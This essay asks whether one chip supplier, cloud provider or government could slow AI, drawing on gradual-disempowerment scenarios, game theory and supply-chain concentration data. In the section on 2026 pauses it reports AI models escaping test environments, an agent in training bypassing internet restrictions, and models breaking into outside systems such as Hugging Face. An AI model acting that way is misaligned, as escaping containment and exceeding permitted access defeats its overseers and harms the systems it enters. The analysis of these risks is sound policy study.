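# Whether a single company or government could slow AI: chipmaking monopolies, cloud providers and the United States government

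## AI failure without a culprit, and the supply chain behind AI

In a diffuse AI failure story, humans lose control of their future through many competitive decisions, with no single culprit and no decisive moment. Writers on AI risk offer such stories as an alternative to the more familiar picture of one powerful system that takes its makers by surprise. In a diffuse story, companies automate because their rivals do, governments go along because other governments do, and by the time most people want to stop, stopping has become ruinous or impossible. These stories usually include the premise that anyone who stepped back would have been replaced by someone else, and events would have gone much the same way.

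AI systems, though, are built and run on compute (processing capacity), which comes from a small number of suppliers. One Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company makes most of those chips. A few American companies own the largest cloud data centres, and the United States government restricts exports at several points in this supply chain. How far any of these actors could slow AI on its own depends on factories, contracts and law as well as on AI itself.

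### Three gradual catastrophes

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try out many messages and keep the ones that work. No such trial shows Bob whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning widens this gap, so institutions that rely on it drift toward their yardsticks. Companies raise profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces bring down complaints, eventually by suppressing them. People notice and patch the rules for a while, until the patching grows too complex for human reasoning and itself becomes a matter of automated trial and error. Incomes rise in the meantime, and thoughtful people disagree in good faith about whether anything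 is wrong, so there may never be a point at which everyone agrees that it is. Christiano allows that some states may put on the brakes, but expects them to "rapidly fall behind" in wealth and military strength. Large attempts at repair eventually run into the combined resistance of millions of automated systems, each pursuing some simple target. He calls this ending a whimper. (The same essay also has a bang, in which AI systems that have learned to seek influence fail all at once.)

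Competition between companies drives the Production Web, a story that the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) told in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and rival technology companies turn it into software that recommends business decisions. The software can do nearly all of a manager's work, and companies that hold back from using it lose ground. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another, until their web can run with no outside input. It sells goods so cheaply that courts looking for harm to consumers find none. By the time humans agree that the companies are working against them, the plants are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out. Critch tells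 the story three times with the same ending but changes who does what. In one telling, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks keep pace and governments demand detailed reports, but laxer countries then boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person is distracted, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Shutting down a single company or AI system would therefore not be enough, and governments could close the web only through a civil war against it and the people who live off it. Critch still considers the problem tractable, and suggests easing the competitive pressure on everyone.

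In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in general terms. They hold that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well largely because they cannot function without humans. Pay for labour is about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can refuse an order. Once AI does this work more cheaply, these systems will no longer depend on people and will have much less reason to keep them content. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens. Loss of human influence in one area also spreads to others, as when companies spend their new wealth on lobbying for lighter rules. All this can happen through people and institutions following their local incentives, without a sudden jump in capability or a plot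 by machines. Those who resist are eventually replaced by those who do not, and a country that forgoes AI to keep its people in charge may find that the strongest economies are those whose people have lost the most power. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. They still believe that people can intervene now, if countries coordinate.

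In each of these accounts, people lose control of AI late, after society has come to rely on it. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the system as a whole could stop anyone who tried to reverse course. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, and placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

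### The route of one AI chip

Any of these futures would need an enormous number of chips, such as the AI accelerators that the American company Nvidia sells. An AI accelerator is a processor that runs neural networks very fast by doing many calculations at once. It starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory builds up patterned layers.

A lithography machine prints each layer of a chip by projecting a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), an older technique, still print most layers on every advanced chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. ASML makes most DUV machines too, though the Japanese company Nikon also sells them.

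ASML shipped only 48 EUV machines in 2025, along with 131 immersion DUV machines, the most capable DUV type, which keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV machines and planned to add 30% for 2027, which would make about 85. In a video on the same results, ASML (2026) expected to ship about 130 immersion machines, no more than the year before. Hsiao (2026) reported in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* that the company plans to expand EUV capacity without building new cleanrooms and sees room to raise its prices. By October, after record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion, ASML was saying that even a further 30% increase in 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces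 expansion plans*. It expected sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026, up from €32.7 billion in 2025.

Besides lithography machines, a chip factory needs many other tools, including ones that deposit thin films, coat the wafer before printing, and etch the printed pattern into the material underneath. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin used industry data from around 2021 to trace who makes them. American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research supplied most of the film-deposition tools, and two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, supplied 96% of the coating tools.

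The factory most likely belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is ASML's largest customer. TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design. Samsung and Intel are the other two chipmakers at the leading edge. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue was $40.2 billion, a third more than a year earlier, and it kept more than half of that as net income (TSMC, 2026). AI is the main reason for the growth. Chips for customers such as Nvidia and its rival AMD were already driving most of TSMC's growth in 2025, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. In response, TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for packaging and for the "2-nanometre" generation of chips (the number is a label and no longer measures any part of the chip). That is well above the $53.6 billion that analysts had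 expected (S&P Global, 2026).

A processor alone is of little use for AI, because it can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Every AI accelerator of this type also needs advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor so closely that they work as one part. TSMC does much of this too, using a process named CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Advanced packaging was approaching 10% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

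A finished accelerator carries the name of the company that designed it. Nvidia designs its chips and writes the software that programmers use to run them, but it owns no chip factory and has other companies do the manufacturing. AMD works the same way, as do Google and Amazon, which design accelerators for their own data centres. All four depend on specialised design software, and Lin put the American share of that market at 96%.

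From there the accelerator goes to a data centre, where technicians mount it in a rack with others. The largest sites hold many thousands of accelerators, connected by fast cables, and need large supplies of electricity and cooling. The leading owners are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out much of their capacity over the internet. The industry calls companies of this size hyperscalers.

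Cloud providers' biggest customers include frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the compute they use. Google designs accelerators, owns the data centres and trains its Gemini models in them. The user at the end of the supply chain may be a student with a chatbot, a software company whose product sends requests to a model thousands of times an hour, or a government department. None of these users needs to own the accelerators that run the model or know where they are.

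### Training and inference, development and deployment

A developer uses its accelerators for training and inference. Training builds a model, which is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer feeds the network vast quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Training a leading model can occupy many thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, and it produces a file containing the final weights. Inference uses that file to answer requests, without changing the weights. One answer costs very little compared with a training run, but the cost recurs with every request, and a model that works on its own for hours costs much more to run than one that answers a question.

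The boundary between training and inference has blurred. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Much of the computing is inference, because the model has to generate the attempts.

Development makes AI systems more capable, while deployment puts existing systems to work in the economy and government. Development relies mainly on training and deployment mainly on inference, but there are exceptions. A bank that retrains an existing model on its own complaint letters is training it for deployment. A developer that runs thousands of copies of its best model to look for better training methods is using inference for development.

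Someone who wants to slow AI has to decide whether to slow development or deployment. If every developer stopped making stronger models tomorrow, the finished models would stay in use, and companies and ministries that had barely begun to use them could spend years reorganising around them. Much of the trouble in the diffuse stories happens at this stage, as management software spreads from firm to firm or officials hand over one task after another. A law requiring human oversight of critical decisions, one of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues list, would hold back deployment, but developers could keep training more capable systems to deploy once the law changed.

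Development and deployment still affect each other over time. Customers' payments help to fund the next model, so slow deployment would eventually leave development short of money, while a more capable model attracts buyers who had no use for the last one. Both also use much of the same hardware. A developer short of chips could often move accelerators between training and inference, so the developer, rather than the supplier that caused the shortage, would choose which to cut.

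## The claim that no single actor could change course

The diffuse stories rest on an argument that their writers seldom set out in full. In numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. Every actor in AI faces competitors.
2. An actor that slows down loses its place to them.
3. The competitors take up what it gave up.
4. So no single actor's restraint changes how much AI the world develops and deploys.

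Developers use this argument too. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026 and defended the change with an argument about what would happen if one developer paused. OpenAI has argued that a developer holding back on its own can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz extends the reasoning to everyone who uses AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he predicts that people who insist on staying in charge of their AI systems will lose to people who don't.

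An actor that falls behind is worse off, but its lower rank does not directly affect how much AI the world has. If OpenAI fell from first place to fifth and nobody else did more than before, the world would have less AI. The conclusion that no single actor could change course therefore depends on step 3, the claim that others would replace the lost work. Because the conclusion covers every actor, one that others could not replace would be enough to refute it.

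### No choice, no difference, or too high a price

"Nobody could have stopped it" can mean that an actor had no choice, that its choice would have made no difference, or that the better choice would have required it to give up too much. People switch between these claims, though each needs its own evidence.

A company has no choice if, for example, a court would order it to keep supplying its customers. Even if it can hold back, doing so makes no difference if others fill the gap, and costs too much if it would bankrupt the company. A small developer could close tomorrow with little harm to anyone but its owners and staff, but AI would progress at about the same pace. If ASML refused to ship EUV machines, the supply of new ones would end everywhere, but its shareholders might find the lost sales intolerable.

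Game theorists have mostly studied what an actor loses by holding back. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) draws on their work to list five conditions that together trap a group in an outcome its members would all like to avoid: there are several independent players; each chooses between restraint and going ahead, which harms the others; each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do; all would be better off if all held back; and an agreement to hold back is hard to enforce. Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five conditions, and that coordination is harder here than it was for nuclear weapons.

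Dasdan's five conditions for a trap do not include replacement, in which others do what the actor who holds back would have done. Fishing boats on an overfished lake fit the conditions well. A boat that stays in harbour loses a day's income, but the fish it would have caught are still in the lake. Staying in harbour is pointless only if the other boats catch those fish on top of their usual catch. Dasdan's trap can therefore explain why an actor loses by holding back without showing that holding back is useless.

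### Replacement as a number

Two numbers give the effect of one actor's decision to stop:

effect = s(1 − r)

Here s is the actor's share of the total, and r is the replacement fraction, meaning the fraction of the actor's withdrawn supply that others replace within a stated time. The effect is the fall in the total, as a fraction of what it would otherwise have been.

Take five developers of equal size, so that s = 0.2, and suppose the other four make up 90% of whatever one of them drops. The total falls by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%. A sole supplier that nobody can replace has s = 1 and r = 0, so the total falls by 1 × 1 = 1, which is a complete stop. The supplier's decision matters fifty times as much as the developer's. (The total in question is the total of whatever the actor supplies. If ASML stopped shipping, there would be no new EUV machines, but the chips already in data centres would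 go on running.)

The replacement fraction usually rises with time, as rivals hire people and build factories. It can also be below 0 or above 1. If the other four developers took the pause as a warning and each cut its own work by a tenth, r would be −0.4 and the total would fall by 28%. If they saw a chance to pull ahead and added more work than the first developer had dropped, r would exceed 1 and the pause would speed AI up. The formula also doesn't account for which developers replace the lost work. An essay in Time describes the common worry that a pause by a careful developer would let a more reckless one shape the future. The total could then stay the same while the danger grew.

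The replacement fraction for a developer depends largely on what happens to its accelerators. If the developer goes out of business, the cloud provider can rent them to a rival. If it pauses but keeps paying the rent, the rival has to find other chips, which may be hard while chips are scarce. A 90% replacement fraction is therefore more plausible for a developer that quits than for one that pauses and can afford to keep its hardware.

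### Developers that held back in 2026

OpenAI announced a voluntary pause less than eight months after Dasdan wrote, at the end of 2025, that such pauses "fail to materialize". According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the highest danger threshold for hacking in the company's safety rules. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while smaller runs went ahead, and described "great cost and delays" to its research.

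Another pause followed in September, after an AI agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on the 20th and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, and then all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to software developers ran as usual throughout, the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

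OpenAI had a choice. It stopped twice in about two months while preparing to sell shares to the public, and a few weeks of delay did not ruin it. It is harder to say whether stopping made any difference to AI as a whole.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow its lead in August. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would need no pause as long as the safeguards in a 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). All the frontier companies had signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier, but Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. By late September, Anthropic showed some signs of slowing down too. 北京商报 reported that the company had suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. The newspaper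 described these steps as a response to Anthropic's own accidents, in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. This is weak evidence that one pause leads to another, because two companies with similar accidents may slow down for similar reasons.

The pauses, which lasted about 25 days in total, were too short to measure how much of the lost work others replaced. If OpenAI did a fifth of the world's frontier development and stopped all of it on those days, the year's total would have fallen by about 1.4% with no replacement and 0.14% with 90% replacement. Nobody measures AI progress finely enough to tell the two apart. Rivals also had little time to react and little to take over, because OpenAI kept its accelerators and customers.

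The safeguards that came out of the August pause may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, and OpenAI will need that extra compute for as long as the monitoring continues.

Anthropic had held back in a different way in April 2026, when it declined to put a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, to use in securing their software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. A lead like that makes a developer almost the only supplier for a while.

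Anthropic did not withhold this class of model for long. On 9 June it released one to the public with added safeguards, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI was preparing to release the model with stronger safeguards. The two companies use different tests, so Astra's rating does not prove that it had caught up with Mythos. Still, a rival had a model with serious hacking ability within about five months. If Anthropic had continued to withhold its model, the world would probably have gained months rather than years.

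### Roles that outlast the companies in them

Critch gives the best defence of this premise in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process turns out much the same whichever person, company or machine carries out each step. Such a process needs something to keep it on course, which Critch calls a control loop. In the Production Web, the control loop is competition, which makes faster-producing firms grow and slower ones shrink, whoever runs them.

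Critch makes the same point with a hypothetical war. Two countries each build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to annihilate the other in response. The response is automatic in one version, while in the other, officials decide under public instructions to retaliate. In both versions, a detection system malfunctions and everyone dies. Human control did not help because the mutual threat remained. Critch would rather change the structure of the situation than the people or machines in it, and he suspects that persuading a whole group is sometimes easier than persuading one member to leave it.

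This explains well how r can come close to 1, especially for deployment, because an enormous number of firms and offices could adopt AI. An insurance company that decides not to automate its claims department is a tiny share of the total, and its competitors are happy to take its customers. Mowshowitz thinks stopping deployment would take far more coordination than stopping development, since nations, firms and individuals all compete and all have work they want done.

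But a role outlasts its occupant only if somebody else can fill it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept and posts as tkgilbert, writes that explaining such failures requires looking at the structure of the whole market, and the first thing he lists is whether there are monopolies. ASML has a monopoly on EUV lithography. If it stopped selling, chipmakers would face as much competitive pressure as ever but have nobody to buy EUV machines from. Critch's argument might still apply inside ASML, since a chief executive who refused to sell could soon be replaced.

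### How strong the pressure is

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, doubts that economic pressure is as strong as the premise requires. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Technologies can also be delayed when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any force above zero as unlimited, which in the formula means rounding r up to 1, and so see a rule as worthless if it fails to stop every dangerous project.

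Most of Grace's examples involve regulators, professions or public opinion in many countries at once, so they are weak evidence of what one company can do alone. They do show that rivals don't always take up work that others have given up. No country has developed a human cloning industry, although she knows of no explicit international agreement against it. If rivals have as much reason to hold back as the first to stop, they can hold back without a treaty.

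She also questions whether AI is an arms race at all, and sets out three simple games between two players. Building AI costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In a "suicide race", everyone loses ten units if anyone builds. In the last game, each of these outcomes has an even chance of happening once anyone builds. Her rules give these average payoffs to one of the players:

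| Game | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Even chance of ruin | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Whatever the rival does, building is the better move in the arms race and the worse one in the suicide race. If the chance of ruin is 50%, the best move is to copy the rival, because building is better if the rival builds (−6 versus −10) and holding back is better if the rival holds back (0 versus −1). With the same payoffs, copying is best whenever the chance of ruin is between 45% and 90%. Below that range the game is an arms race, and above it the game is a suicide race.

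Grace says she made these numbers up, so the 45% is not a finding about AI. The games still show how a single actor might change the course of events without controlling much of the total. In the copying range, where r turns negative, a developer that visibly holds back gives its rivals a reason to hold back too. But the rivals have to agree about the danger. Anthropic's position in August 2026, that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, is roughly what one would expect from a player who thinks the risk is lower.

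In another of Grace's models, a developer can help even if it loses the race. The rival spends everything on capabilities and nothing on safety, but half of the developer's safety work also makes the rival's system safer. With the numbers Grace chose, the developer's best choice is to put all its effort into safety, even though this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. The world still gets advanced AI, but it is safer. The four-step argument leaves out this possibility because it is only about how much AI there is.

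### How many actors there are

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, makes the simpler objection that there aren't many people to persuade. A few countries and a few companies lead in AI, and dozens of people control them. If AI systems do what their owners want, these people will have truthful advisers telling them that they are about to lose everything through their rivalry. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish a rival that cheats, and cooperation can become stable. According to the notes, all this is much weaker if the AI systems have aims of their own.

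Repeated dealings sustain cooperation only if the players are patient, the game has no end, and everyone can see what the others do. Dasdan replies that AI development does not meet these conditions. The pauses of 2026 support him on the last one, since outsiders knew about them largely because OpenAI chose to announce them. A company that promised to stop training but secretly continued might go undetected for some time.

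Agreement among a few leaders is different from one actor slowing AI alone, but both become easier as the number of actors falls. To build the most convincing version of gradual disempowerment, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* assumes about 20 frontier companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting models for particular markets. If 20 developers each produce the same amount and the others replace 90% of what a departing developer produced, one departure lowers total output by 0.5%. The claim that no single actor could change course fits a market this crowded, but the market for lithography machines is far more concentrated.

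### The missing suppliers

Critch's post does not name a chipmaker or any other supplier essential to the automated firms. In its Production Web story, a new generation of manufacturers can build almost anything, given the right materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Such manufacturers would not need ASML or TSMC. In a faster version of the story, automated organisations make deals with human companies for computing resources, and nobody refuses to sell.

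Kulveit and colleagues also leave the suppliers out of their analysis of the economy, culture and the state. They observe that AI systems can be copied "at the cost of computing resources", which treats compute as something anyone with money can buy. Dasdan counts low entry barriers among the reasons AI is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. That fairly describes writing software on top of an existing model, but not making the machines that print the chips. Grace comes closest to the question, since she includes hardware manufacturers among the people one might persuade to stop advancing AI, and "seller choices" among the ways to reduce the supply of compute. But she does not ask which sellers could do this, or how much difference each could make.

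The omission is easier to defend for the end of these stories than for the beginning. Once automated factories can make their own lithography machines, every human supplier can be replaced, and a refusal to sell would come too late. Critch does not say how long it would take to reach that point. Until then, the firms in his web would still need chips made with ASML's machines.

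## What makes a supplier a chokepoint, and when that gives it leverage

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that others need, that one or very few actors control, and that can't be replaced soon. ASML's EUV machines are the standard example. Most suppliers with a large market share aren't chokepoints, and some that are still can't force anyone to comply with their demands.

In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) explains why leading a market is not enough to create a chokepoint. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it takes only about 13% of global imports. A country shut out of the American market could still sell to nearly 90% of the world economy. At a true chokepoint, a country that is shut out can still reach only about a tenth of the market.

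Even a supplier with nearly 90% of a market has little leverage if other companies could make the same product. Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers in the data that Lin used, but these machines are fairly simple, and five other countries, including China, also made them. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan therefore looks for high barriers to entry as well as a lack of substitutes, and asks whether buyers could innovate to avoid needing the product.

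Medical masks looked like a chokepoint for a few months. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China, and American factories met less than a tenth of demand. China then kept its masks for its own people, and American shops ran out. According to Fishman, masks were plentiful again by the summer, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. But a few months is a long time for a hospital, so whether a substitute comes soon enough depends on how long the buyers can wait.

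Some shortages last for years without anyone controlling a chokepoint. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from less than two in 2008. The delay holds back data centres, but no single supplier is withholding electricity that it could be persuaded to release.

### Weaponized interdependence

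Much of the current thinking about chokepoints comes from two political scientists, Farrell and Newman. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer prefers to join where most others already are. Businesses build these networks to save money, but governments later find that they can use them against other countries.

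One of these hubs is SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 it had about 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without access to it had great difficulty moving money abroad.

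A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies did the latter when they cut Russian banks off from SWIFT.

For both uses, a government needs jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions. Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to order them to cut off other countries. If the hubs are in several countries, their governments may have to act together.

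SWIFT is hard to displace because a new payment network is worth little until many banks have joined. ASML's position rests on how hard its EUV machine is to build. A working rival machine would be valuable to its first customer, so a single successful competitor could end that position. Farrell and Newman are also writing about states. They treat a company mostly as something a government uses, and have less to say about one that decides on its own to stop supplying.

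### What a threat is worth

Suppose a factory earns 100 with a supplier's chemical and would earn 70 with the next-best one. The supplier's threat to cut off the factory is then worth 30, so the owner should accept a demand that costs 20 and refuse one that costs 40. If somebody develops a substitute that would earn the factory 95, the threat is worth only 5, even though the supplier sells as much as before.

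This is the central idea in the work of three economists. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, call the two outcomes the inside option (comply and keep the supply) and the outside option (refuse and make do without it). The gap between them is the most that a threat can extract. They also give a formula for the gap. With constant returns to scale, the fraction of its output that a target keeps after losing the supply is:

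output kept = (1 − Ω)^(1/(σ − 1))

Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes to the goods it would lose. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the target can replace those goods with others. The formula holds for σ above 1. At 1 or below, the target stops producing if it loses any input.

The same formula can describe a buyer that gets a single input from several suppliers, with Ω as the share that comes from the one making the threat. If the suppliers' versions are fairly good substitutes for one another (σ = 5), the results are:

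| Share from the threatening supplier | Output lost if it stops |
|---|---|
| 45% | 14% |
| 55% | 18% |
| 85% | 38% |
| 95% | 53% |
| 100% | 100% |

Ten extra points of market share add 4 points to the loss in the middle of the table and 15 near the top, and the last five points of share add 47. Clayton and colleagues conclude in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) that a country can take away much of a dominant supplier's power by developing even a small alternative. Russia did something like this after 2014 by building up its own payment system and connecting it to Chinese ones. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions had a rather muted effect.

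The formula assumes that the target is small enough for the remaining suppliers to serve without running short. That is reasonable for a threat against one country or company, but not for a supplier that stops selling to everyone. Suppose a supplier has 90% of a market and its rivals, with the other 10%, can raise their output by half within a year. Their extra output is just about enough to supply a customer that buys 5% of the world's supply if the large supplier cuts it off. But if the large supplier cuts off everyone, its rivals replace only 5 of the missing 90 percentage points, a replacement fraction of about 6%, and the world loses 85% of its supply. A supplier can therefore have little power over any one buyer and still be able to slow the whole industry.

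### Concentration on a single scale

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The economist Albert Hirschman devised it in 1945 to study how countries come to depend on their trading partners, although economists now use it mostly for companies. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. Ten companies with 10% each give 10 × 100 = 1,000. One company with 90% contributes 90² = 8,100, and the rest of the market adds at most another 100. A sole supplier gives the maximum, 100² = 10,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

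Akimitsu applied the index to each layer of the AI supply chain, with figures as of July 2026:

| Layer | Largest shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top company, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud | Top three together, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of AI models | Top company, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

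The figures in the lower rows are rougher than those in the upper rows. The data on model use comes from OpenRouter, a single service that routes requests to many developers' models, and the cloud shares measure revenue because nobody publishes a full count of the chips. But the differences between the layers are far too large to be explained by these errors. The diffuse stories are mostly set in the layers at the bottom of the table, which have many suppliers.

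The index also depends on whether organisations or countries are counted as the actors. Akimitsu puts the index for organisations that produce frontier models at about 490 in 2025. The index by country was about 5,500 in the first seven months of 2026, up from about 3,000 in 2023, because nearly all of these organisations are American or Chinese. Even if rivals could easily replace a developer, most of them may be under the same government.

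### Cheap inputs and expensive ones

Gallium, a metal used in some chips, has an index of 9,804 because China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply, but it makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics, that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product by 1% times the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up a thousandth of the cost, even a tenfold rise in its price raises the product's cost by less than 1%, and manufacturers would pay it. But if they can't get the input at all and there is no substitute, they can't make the product.

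Clayton and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion. Take an input that accounts for 1% of a producer's spending. If substitutes are good (σ = 5), losing it cuts output by about a quarter of 1%. With σ at 1.01 the loss is 63%, and at 1 or below production stops. The supplier of a cheap but irreplaceable input can do very little by raising its price and a great deal by refusing to sell. (A cheap input is also cheap to stockpile, so its buyers can protect themselves for a while if they see the refusal coming.)

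Electricity is nearly the reverse. Once the hardware is in place, it is the largest single cost of running a model, so a price rise does affect the companies that run AI. But many producers generate it, and a data centre that pays more can usually keep running, so electricity can make AI more expensive without giving any of its suppliers the power to stop it.

### What the index does not measure

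ASML scores 10,000 whether its managers, the Dutch government or the American government has the final say over its exports. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, but Clayton and colleagues note that the United States typically presses it to join in financial sanctions. Market share identifies the company at the chokepoint, but who can give that company orders depends on the law and on its own suppliers.

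The index also doesn't measure how quickly buyers would notice if a supplier stopped. A chipmaker that misses a delivery of lithography machines still has the ones it owns, while a customer that rents computing by the hour can lose it within the hour. Cloud computing scores about a seventh as high as EUV lithography on the index, but a cloud provider could disrupt its own customers much sooner than a lithography supplier could.

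Cutting off a customer may also do the supplier too much harm. Fishman's example is Canada, which sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly redirect its pipelines. This gives Washington enormous power on paper, but one economist estimated that a 25% tariff on Canadian goods would cost American households about $700 each. President Trump exempted most of those goods soon after taking office, and by December 2025 the average tariff Canada actually faced was 3.1%.

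A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt whoever made it. Clayton and colleagues point out that a great power may carry out such a threat anyway, because it expects to make more threats later and wants them to be believed. A company with one product and only one dramatic threat to make has much less reason to do so.

### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes three conditions that a medium-sized country must meet to get its way with a great power:

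1. It controls a chokepoint that the great power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the great power more than it would cost the country that controls the chokepoint.
3. The country can withstand escalation for long enough.

Vertical escalation stays within the same supply chain, for example by cutting off parts the supplier needs. Horizontal escalation moves to another area, such as finance or military protection. Dylan drew the conditions from interviews about a single case, the Dutch–American negotiations over exports of ASML's machines, so they are a proposal rather than an established rule. The conditions can also apply to a company.

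Tarnfilm, a hypothetical company, is the only maker of a film that every AI accelerator needs. It sells €200 million of film a year, a thousandth of what the finished accelerators cost to make. Its customers keep a three-month supply, and a rival would need 18 months to produce its own. Tarnfilm spends €15 million a month on wages and other bills and has €30 million in the bank. It threatens to stop selling unless its customers accept outside safety inspections of their data centres.

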